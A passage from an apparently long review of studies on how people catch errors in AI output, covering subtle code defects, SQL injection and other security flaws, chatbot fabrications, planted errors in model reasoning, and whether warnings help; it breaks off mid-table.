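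Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis did so even though they had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Similarly, in five programming tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

A bad experience can also make people worse at using an AI system. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that after people trusted an AI system when their own judgement would have been better, they trusted it less on the next task. They tended to do worse on that task as a result, because the system was more accurate than they were on average.

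### Whether errors on easy tasks put people off more

Several researchers have asked the related question of whether people rely less on an AI system after it fails at an easy task. An error on such a task is often easy to notice, but it may not be.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that an automated aid's errors harmed trust and performance more when they occurred on easy tasks. In one of their two experiments, participants searched for targets with an aid that missed them either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also began reporting targets on weaker evidence, and they performed worse overall than participants whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

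In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same result with generative AI but mostly didn't find it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

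More errors led to lower bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But where the errors occurred made little difference. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so the result is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

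Two other results from the same experiment suggest an effect. Participants answered survey questions before and after about how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on simple diagrams lowered these expectations significantly more than errors on complex ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid clearly less than those who saw five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues found the second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

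One likely reason for the disagreement with the 2006 study is that participants in the diagram experiment knew about every error. They saw each failed diagram next to the sketch it was meant to match, and then a summary of the results. In most settings, people have to notice an AI system's errors for themselves, and they notice more of them on easy tasks.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. Participants read 30 sentences, each with a label saying whether it described a laptop or a jacket, and said whether they agreed with the label. In each of three groups, eight of the 30 labels were wrong, so the labels were always 73% accurate. Afterwards, participants estimated the accuracy at 66% if the errors were on easy sentences, 73% if they were on difficult ones and 78% if they were on sentences that could describe either product,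 such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The last group gave the highest estimate because they had missed many of the errors. They agreed with 67% of the labels on the ambiguous sentences, although only two of those ten labels were correct.

The same could have happened in the 2006 experiments. When an aid misses a target that is hard to see, the participant may miss it too, and then has no reason to blame the aid. In the diagram experiment, by contrast, errors on complex diagrams were no easier to overlook than errors on simple ones.

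A difference in noticing can't explain every result, though. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) showed 905 current or expecting parents some of a parenting chatbot's failed answers, which other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is more understandable than one about baby food, though neither helps. Of the participants who saw the more reasonable failures, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Both groups saw answers that plainly failed to help, so the strangeness of an error seems to matter in its own right.

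The other differences between the studies are harder to weigh:

- *Doing the task oneself.* Participants in 2006 searched for the targets too, so they could compare the aid's failure with their own success. Participants in the diagram experiment watched the tool work for an imaginary user. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment on recognising images, gives this explanation weak support. Trust fell slightly more after a failure by the aid if the person had got the answer right alone, but the difference was only marginal.
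- *Having an alternative.* A participant who distrusted the aid in 2006 could rely on their own eyes, and the parents could read articles. In the diagram experiment, anyone who didn't use the tool had no chance of the reward.
- *A pattern that was easy to learn.* The ten diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so participants could see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures as long as they can predict them. Someone who learned that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and their average bid would hardly change.
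- *Expectations of AI.* People who follow news about AI may already know that it can fail at simple things. That would fit the result for participants who rarely read about AI, if it holds up.

A low bid or a preference for parenting articles doesn't show that a person would check the AI's output more carefully. Someone who uses an AI tool less often may be just as careless when they do use it, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had to use the agent. To test whether seeing an obvious error improves later checking, researchers could show one to only half of the participants, then give everyone the same subtle probes and clean items. If those who saw the error caught more of the probes but also objected to more of the clean items, the error might only have made them more suspicious.

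## Security flaws in code that passes its tests

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a programmer could find most of the silent defects by working through the task's requirements one at a time. This method often misses security flaws, because a program can contain them and still do everything the user asked for. To find them, a programmer has to ask how an attacker could misuse the program.

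### A query built from unchecked input

The best-known example is *SQL injection*. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a program looks up an employee by inserting whatever the user types between the quotation marks of a query. If the user types E042, the query is:

`SELECT * FROM employees WHERE employeeID = 'E042'`

The database returns that employee's record. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the query becomes:

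`SELECT * FROM employees WHERE employeeID = '' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the ID, so the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, every employee matches. To fix the flaw, a programmer writes the query as a prepared statement, with a placeholder for the ID (`WHERE employeeID = ?`), and sends the ID to the database separately. The database then searches for an employee whose ID is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

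A test that looks up E042 would pass before and after the repair, so only a test that tries the attack can catch the flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which measures how securely coding agents write software, therefore uses separate security tests to check that an attack fails.

AI systems often produce working code with security flaws. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark called BaxBench, in which roughly half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly were open to attack. In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues describe ChatGPT code for uploading files to a website. The code works, but a visitor could use it to overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. They argue that developers tend to accept code once it gives the expected result, often because they don't know what else to look for.

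### Security flaws and an ordinary bug in the same code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review, so that participants wouldn't know to look for security problems.

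Eighty participants received code with an SQL injection flaw. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that affected only an unusual case.

| Version | Found the security flaw | Found the ordinary bug |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |
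| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 37 of 66 (56%) |

The two groups found the ordinary bug about equally often, so the low rate for the unchecked number probably doesn't mean that the group reviewing it was less careful. A researcher who used only SQL injection would have concluded that reviewers notice security flaws more often than ordinary bugs, and one who used only the unchecked number would have concluded the opposite, even though both flaws come from the same mistake of failing to check what the user enters.

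Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the attacks are. SQL injection appears in textbooks and a popular web comic, and many of the people who caught it said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Reviewers whose code contained the unchecked number had to think of the attack themselves, much as the programmers in the previous section had to think of back-to-back classes.

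People who found the ordinary bug were not significantly more likely to find the security flaw. The sample was too small to rule out a connection, but the result is a reason not to assume that a test with ordinary bugs would reveal a decline in people's ability to find security flaws.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

The reviewers in 2021 didn't know that security mattered. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested how much difference it makes to tell them. They gave 150 people, most of them experienced developers, 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a web service, and asked them to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests. It had two security flaws:

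- *Password in the log.* When a certain database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file.
- *Outdated algorithm.* The code scrambled passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly.

One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. One of these three also had to work through a general checklist of 22 questions, and another had to work through a checklist of seven questions that all applied to this code.

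| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers who received security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are catches divided by misses. With both flaws and all three instructed groups combined, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for one short instruction.

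The checklists added no clear benefit. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, but there are also good reasons to expect a small effect. A checklist can remind a reviewer to look at how the code protects passwords, but the reviewer still has to know that MD5 is weak. One participant with a checklist judged MD5 a good choice and later wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A few others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

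The instruction also changes which flaws are useful for measuring skill loss. Only one person in 33 found the password in the log without the instruction, so a test using that flaw could barely register a decline. About half of the reviewers found it when given the instruction, which leaves room to measure a change in either direction. Braz and colleagues considered both flaws suitably difficult because 37% and 53% of all participants found them. But those averages combine people who had the instruction with people who didn't, so they don't show that only 3% found the password without it.

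Neither experiment included clean items, so we don't know how many false alarms the instruction caused. The researchers counted a catch only if the reviewer identified the actual flaw, but greater readiness to report problems probably still explains some of the catches. In the 2021 experiment, which included a second review after a warning, three participants said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident that it was a problem.

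*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 vulnerable code changes, each paired with a version in which the flaw had been fixed. The best reviewer found 78.1% of the flaws. The same pairing could provide suitable clean items for testing human reviewers, since each clean item would differ from its probe only in the flaw.

### When an AI assistant supplies the flaw

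The code in both experiments came from the researchers, not from an AI system. People might review AI-written code differently, but the evidence is mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labeled as written by either a person or an AI system. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no clear effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), however, cites an eye-tracking study in which developers searched code more when they knew that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written it.

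*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early study of AI assistants and security, measured the security of the code people submitted, not how many flaws they detected. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks and let 33 of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. In a task that involved adding a student to a database, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The assistant often inserted the user's input directly into the query, as in the employee example.

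On average, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure than people without it did, on every task. One person with the assistant wrote tests for a function that signs messages, saw them pass and submitted a solution that was insecure.

These results are a weak basis for conclusions about current AI systems. The AI model dates from 2022, and the overall effect on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056) when Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small web application and to pay attention to security. They found no significant difference in security between people who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

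The overconfidence may not come from AI either. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found that nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, yet most people in both groups were confident that they had. Copilot had no significant effect on their self-assessments.

*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) tested whether students would notice flaws in code from an AI assistant that the researchers had manipulated to make insecure suggestions. About half of the students (31) said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, but 28 of them submitted the insecure code anyway. Only three students in the whole study avoided it, and only one of those three identified the attack. Counting every secure submission as a detection would therefore have produced three detections when only one student had recognised the problem.

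Professionals' checking also fell short of their stated distrust. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) followed 14 developers as they coded with AI. Most said they didn't fully trust it with security, but none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two caught security issues without a reminder. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than a planned review is, but with so few participants, the true share of developers who catch issues without a reminder could be much higher or lower than two in 14.

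In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) ran an experiment with 76 freelance developers, using an assistant that recommended MD5 for storing passwords. Of the participants who received a notice about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted the weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure.

Specific security instructions still help developers who use AI. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelance developers to write code for user registration. Those told to store passwords securely produced significantly more secure code, and also asking them to use AI did not weaken the effect. As in the Perry study, the researchers scored the finished code, so the improvement could come from better requests to the AI, better checking of its answers, or both.

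At work, developers may have too little time to look for every kind of flaw. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking AI code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

### Missing knowledge or not looking

A reviewer may miss an SQL injection flaw because they do not know about this kind of attack, in which case training could help. If they know about it but were not thinking about security, a short instruction might be enough.

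To tell whether people missed a flaw because they lacked the knowledge or because they weren't looking for it, researchers can have them review the code without a hint, then tell them to look for security flaws and have them review it again. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Most of those 13 said they had needed a reminder to focus on security, so their first miss was poor evidence that they lacked the knowledge. The warning helped much less with the unchecked number. Of the 52 people who had missed it, only 7 found it on the second review.

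A second miss doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. After learning the answer, people who had never found the unchecked number blamed inattention (ten mentions) or a focus on other aspects of the code (nine) more often than a lack of knowledge or experience (six). In eight cases, they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. People may have underreported their lack of knowledge, since an oversight is easier to admit. A more reliable third step would be to point to the relevant line and ask what would happen if someone entered a negative number. Speckmann and Unkelbach used the same kind of follow-up when they asked people directly who took the animals on the Ark.

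The second review also gives people more time with the code, and Braz and colleagues had no group that reviewed it again without a warning. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because nobody found the ordinary bug the second time. But people searching for a vulnerability may ignore other bugs. The 2022 experiment avoids the problem of extra time by having different people review the code with and without the instruction, but it can't show which individuals knew about a flaw and failed to look for it.

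Suppose a company tests its reviewers before and after a year of working with AI. At the start, they find 60% of security flaws without a hint and 80% when told to look for them. A year later, they find only 40% without a hint. If they still find 80% when told to look, they have probably kept the knowledge but check for security less often on their own. If they find only 50% when told to look, they have probably also become worse at recognising the flaws. A researcher who ran only the test without a hint would see the same drop in both cases.

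The order of the tests matters because people who have just searched for security flaws will probably keep looking for them. A questionnaire can have the same effect. In Yardim and colleagues' pilot, a student opened the final survey before starting the task and saw its questions about security, so the researchers began telling participants not to open it until the end.

A yearly test has the same problem. Reviewers who remember that last year's test was about security may look for security flaws even without a hint, which could hide a decline in how often they do so at work. The company could test different reviewers each year, but it would then need more people to detect the same change and couldn't track any one person's skill over time.

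## Small and large fabrications in chatbot answers

Braz and colleagues compared two security flaws that differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Factual questions give researchers more control because they can keep the question the same and vary how inaccurate the answer is. Nahar and colleagues (2024) tried this with 419 people in *Fakes of Varying Shades*.

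### One question with three answers

The 54 questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions for testing language models. According to *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), TruthfulQA's creators built the questions around human misconceptions. For each question, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, wrote one true answer, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication.

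One question is what colour the sun looks from space. The true answer is white. The sun often looks yellow from the ground, and many people assume it looks yellow from space too, so a false answer can match what the reader already believes.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who saw all three answers to the same question could have worked out the truth by comparing them, so Nahar and colleagues divided up the versions using a *Latin square*. With three questions and three groups of people, it looks like this:

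| | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | True | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
| Group 2 | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication | True |
| Group 3 | Major fabrication | True | Minor fabrication |

In the Latin square design, each person sees all three kinds of answer but each question only once, and each question appears equally often in every version. All three averages therefore cover the same 54 questions, so an obscure question affects all of them. If the major fabrications had instead been put into questions that most people can answer and the minor ones into obscure questions, people would have caught more of the major ones even if size made no difference.

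The averages can still hide large differences between individual questions, as the 39% for silent defects did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

### Why a rating above the midpoint matters

Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The detection rate here is the share of fabrications that people rated as inaccurate.

| Version | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Detection rate, no warning | Detection rate, warning |
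|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Participants rated the minor fabrications about 0.7 points lower than the true answers, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the minor fabrications' average rating of 3.29 was still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards believing them. In ordinary use, someone reads one answer and decides whether to act on it. Believing a fabrication slightly less than a true answer doesn't protect them if they still believe it. A researcher who reported only that ratings fell as fabrications got larger would miss that people failed to catch about three-quarters of the minor ones.

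People may also have missed minor fabrications because they didn't know the correct fact, whereas in the Moses illusion they usually know the right name. Someone who has always thought that the sun looks yellow from space doesn't have the knowledge to catch that error, and might even mark the true answer as wrong. This person would probably miss the error both before and after a year of relying on AI, so a researcher couldn't use the item to measure skill loss.

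The major fabrications appear more useful for measuring a decline in detection ability, because people start out detecting about half of them. Suppose a year of relying on AI lowered people's d′ by 0.3 and left their false alarm rate unchanged. Detection would fall from 48% to about 37% for the major fabrications and from 25% to about 17% for the minor ones. The larger drop would be easier to measure, but it would be evidence about people's knowledge only if they had rejected the major fabrications for being false.

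### What changed along with the size

The major fabrications also brought in alarming language and claims of secrecy. Here are two invented answers to the question about the sun that differ in the same way:

> From space, the sun looks yellow.

> From space, the sun is a sickly green, a fact that space agencies have hidden for decades to prevent mass panic.

A reader could reject the second answer without knowing what colour the sun is, because it sounds like a conspiracy theory. The difference between 25% and 48% therefore combines the effects of a larger falsehood and a suspicious style, and the experiment can't separate them.

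To separate them, researchers could write large falsehoods in a sober style. "The sun looks green from space because its light is strongest in the green part of the spectrum" is as wrong as the conspiracy version, but it reads like a textbook. They would also need true answers that sound alarming. For example, US health officials withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades in the Tuskegee study. If people rejected true statements like this about as often as the alarming fabrications, they would be reacting to the style.

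It is easier to vary only the size of an error when the answer is a number. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked people to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, then showed them advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model at five levels, from far too low to far too high. The drawback is that people start from different guesses. If a jar holds 856 jellybeans and someone has guessed 200, advice to say 400 is badly wrong but still brings them closer to the right number. A false answer about the sun doesn't have this drawback, because it is equally false for everybody.

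"Minor" is also ambiguous in a longer answer, where it can describe how far a claim is from the truth or how much of the text is false. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* counts a whole response as hallucinated even if only a small part is false, and notes that an AI judge may mark such a response as correct. An answer with one badly wrong sentence among nine true ones would be major in the first sense and minor in the second. Two research teams could therefore both report results for "minor fabrications" after testing quite different errors.

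### Whether a general warning helps

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning raised detection by 6.5 percentage points for minor fabrications and 9 points for major ones. These increases are nearly equal on the scale used to calculate d′ (0.19 and 0.23), so the warning seems to have helped about equally with both. The average rating of the true answers hardly changed, which suggests that people didn't simply become more suspicious of everything. The false-alarm rate would be better evidence, though, because an average can stay the same while a few more people reject true answers.

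Other research on warnings is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it considered. The findings probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish *skepticism* (recognising that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate accuracy, which is close to measuring skepticism. A warning that answers may be inaccurate is directly relevant to those ratings, but it may have less influence on what people do.

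*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a message that discredited AI as a source before people read a misleading AI-written article. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the message lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misinformation.

The best-known failure of a warning provides little evidence about error detection. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose three cases and then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for a different diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. But the researchers had given every case signs of both conditions, so the feedback contained no plain error to catch. Students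 also rejected most of the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

Bo and colleagues gave people AI advice that was definitely right or wrong, at least in the half of their experiment that used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The 400 participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's advice and answered again. The researchers compared three measures: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. These measures generally made people less likely to follow both bad and good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to follow the AI, and only on the LSAT questions.

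At least one other experiment had a positive result. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Hwang and colleagues in which telling people about possible hallucinations made them less likely to accept AI-generated misinformation. The effect was strongest among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

I think a general warning most likely has a small effect that appears when people are already judging accuracy and often disappears when they are busy with something else. More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people detected more errors after learning where the AI system tended to fail. Braz and colleagues' instruction to look for security issues also raised detection far more than Nahar and colleagues' warning did, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

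Users seem to prefer specific advice too. Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) rated phrases like "AI can make mistakes" poorly and liked direct prompts such as "double-check for accuracy". Most of them already knew that AI makes errors, so the vaguer phrases gave them no new information. Their preference doesn't show that direct prompts would help them catch more errors.

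Telling participants that some answers contain errors is a general warning, so a test of skill loss should use the same instructions every time.

### When people can search the web

Nahar and colleagues' participants had to judge from the answer alone. In a follow-up experiment in 2025, researchers asked 560 people to rate true answers, minor fabrications and major fabrications. One group saw a fixed set of search results with each answer, another ran its own searches, and a control group had no search results.

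Both groups with search results rated the fabrications as less accurate than the control group did. People who ran their own searches also gave the true answers higher ratings and felt more confident in their judgements. Greater suspicion can't explain this combination, because it would have lowered the ratings of the true answers too.

That overall result doesn't show whether search helped equally with minor and major fabrications. Search could help more with the minor ones, because people miss so many of them without it. But it can expose a false detail only if the results cover that detail. Suppose an answer is right that the sun looks white from space but names the wrong astronaut as the first to report it. Someone who searched for the colour would find that part was right, and might then trust the name more. The sun's colour is easy to look up, so an experiment built on such questions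 could overstate how much search helps people catch errors in supporting details.

Citations and explanations shown with an answer also affect how much readers rely on it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which source citations, which give readers something to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation can make an answer feel complete.

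Allowing search also changes what a probe measures, because people who don't know the fact can still succeed by deciding to check and choosing a good query. If a company's staff always have a browser open, testing them without search would show little about how they normally check answers.

### Which results depend on the model

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and later models hallucinate less. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported average hallucination rates of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on one hard benchmark. OpenAI has since replaced both models. The site also noted that models that reasoned for longer gave more detailed answers with more claims, and so more chances for error.

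The kinds of errors that reach users have probably changed too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch and that problems now come from mostly correct summaries and convincing false answers. If so, the minor fabrications from 2024 resemble current errors more closely than the major ones do, since the major ones made alarming claims about secrets.

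The exact figures in the 2024 experiment depend heavily on the sentences GPT-3.5 produced for "minor" and "major" fabrications. A newer model given the same instructions might write major fabrications in the sober tone of an encyclopedia. People would then probably catch fewer of them, and the gap in detection between the two kinds could shrink. The finding that people catch major fabrications more often is more likely to hold than the exact figures, since the experts in *EduPanel* also caught larger errors more often. It may still fail in some cases, because a larger error can be more plausible than a smaller one.

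The warning's effect depends more on the readers than on the model. In 2024, a notice that AI answers might be inaccurate may have been news to some participants. People who have since seen such a notice under every chatbot answer might ignore it.

Writing style also gives readers little help in deciding which texts to check. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people judge news texts and found that participants could not reliably tell any of six models' writing from a human's. This result concerns who wrote a text, and a reader who can't tell could still notice a false claim.

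A newer experiment shows how much detection can vary among wrong answers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 AI-written answers to medical questions, five of them inaccurate.

| Topic of the wrong answer | Rated it inaccurate | Rated it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 27.0% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 21.7% |
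| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 11.3% |

The remaining participants were neutral. People also wrongly rejected 14% of the accurate answers on average. They caught the error about heartburn far more often than the one about chest pain, where bad advice could be much more dangerous. Denecke and Gabarron labeled the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, so some of the disagreement could reflect doubtful labels. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the AI system worded them differently across answers, and the researchers didn't vary them independently of accuracy and tone.

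Another reason to reuse the same errors in repeated tests is that models improve. If a researcher had the latest model write new fabrications each year, the fabrications would probably become more convincing, and the detection rate could fall even if readers' skill stayed the same.

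## Omissions, contradictions and inventions in a model's reasoning

Every fabrication in Nahar and colleagues' experiment was a statement, so a reader could ask whether it was true. An AI answer can also be faulty because it omits something its conclusion depends on. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared omissions with two kinds of false statement. They planted all three in chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer.

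### One argument spoiled in three ways

The researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each a photo with a short text, from a collection that labels them morally acceptable or unacceptable. For every scenario they prepared one item whose verdict matched the label and one whose verdict contradicted it. Each of 800 online workers judged one item.

The reasoning contained one planted error or none. An invented scenario can show how the errors differ. A man parks in a disabled bay outside a supermarket, and the text includes the details that he is in a hurry and has no permit.

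| Version | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Clean | This is a disabled bay. The man has no permit. Someone who needs the bay may now have nowhere to park. It is wrong to park there. |
| Omission | This is a disabled bay. Someone who needs the bay may now have nowhere to park. It is wrong to park there. |
| Contradiction | This is a disabled bay. The man has no permit. **His permit entitles him to the space.** Someone who needs the bay may now have nowhere to park. It is wrong to park there. |
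| Invention | This is a disabled bay. The man has no permit. **A woman in a wheelchair is waiting behind his car.** Someone who needs the bay may now have nowhere to park. It is wrong to park there. |

Contradictions and inventions (which Park and colleagues call hallucinations) are errors of *commission*, meaning that the text contains something wrong. A reader can catch the contradiction by comparing two sentences, and the invention by looking at the photo. To catch the omission, they have to work out what the conclusion depends on and notice that part of it is missing. People are bad at this in other settings too. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, use the term *omission neglect* for people's difficulty in noticing that important information is missing, for example from an advertisement.

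GPT-4V wrote the clean reasoning. GPT-5.2, a newer model, screened it for all three kinds of error, and two people then checked it. The researchers added the errors by following fixed rules, and an AI checker looked for the intended error and any others. Two people then reviewed 120 of the edited items. They found the intended error in 95.8% of them and an unintended error in 3.3%, and judged that 97.5% still read coherently.

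The coherence check matters most for contradictions, because a sentence that clashes with the text around it can stand out even to someone who isn't following the argument. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, using contradictions that a language model had written into the papers. People rated 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

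### Detection rates and d′

Participants answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
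| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% in the first row is the false-alarm rate. For omissions, d′ is z(39.4%) − z(15.5%) = −0.269 + 1.015 = 0.746. For contradictions it is 0.496 + 1.015 = 1.511, and for inventions it is 0.421 + 1.015 = 1.436.

All three calculations use the same false-alarm rate, so ranking the errors by d′ must give the same order as ranking them by detection rate. The false-alarm rate also cancels out when we subtract one d′ from another, so the gap between omissions and contradictions would be about three-quarters of a standard deviation whatever that rate was. But it does affect how far detection of each kind of error is from guessing. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, d′ for omissions would be only 0.26.

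Some of the participants who said yes to an omission probably hadn't noticed it. If people who missed the omission said yes as often as people who saw reasoning without errors, about 28% noticed it, compared with 63% for contradictions and 60% for inventions. Participants could explain their answers in a text box but didn't have to, so a yes doesn't prove that someone noticed the actual error.

Showing each person a single item avoids a problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed more silent defects after learning that the code could be faulty. But one yes-or-no answer isn't enough to track one person's skill, so the d′ values describe only the group. The group estimates are also fairly rough. About 200 people saw each kind of reasoning, so if a researcher repeated the test a year later with as many people, detection of omissions would have to fall by about 10 percentage points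 for the drop to be unlikely to be due to chance.

The false-alarm rate is an average of two very different figures. Only 4% of participants reported an error in clean reasoning when the verdict matched the label, compared with 27% when it contradicted the label. Those 27% may have been right to object, rather than simply disliking the conclusion. Valid reasoning from true premises can't reach a false conclusion, so if the verdict was wrong, something in the reasoning must have been wrong too, even if it contained none of the three planted errors. A researcher who wants indisputably clean items should use only those with a correct verdict.

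### What confident wording changes

The researchers also randomly varied the tone of the reasoning by changing a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "possibly", neutral versions used "likely" and "suggests", and confident versions used "definitely" and "without doubt". With hedged wording, 50.4% of participants said there was an error, compared with 40.5% with confident wording, but agreement and trust barely changed.

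It would be easy to read this as a drop of ten points in the detection rate, but the figures seem to include clean items. The shares for the three tones average about 46%. The average of all four rows in the table above is 47.6%, while the average without the clean row is 58.2%. The drop therefore combines catches and false alarms, and at least two different changes could have produced it. The following figures are invented, but both rows match the overall shares of 50.4% and 40.5%:

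| Possible explanation | Hedged: errors caught | Hedged: false alarms | Confident: errors caught | Confident: false alarms | Change in d′ |
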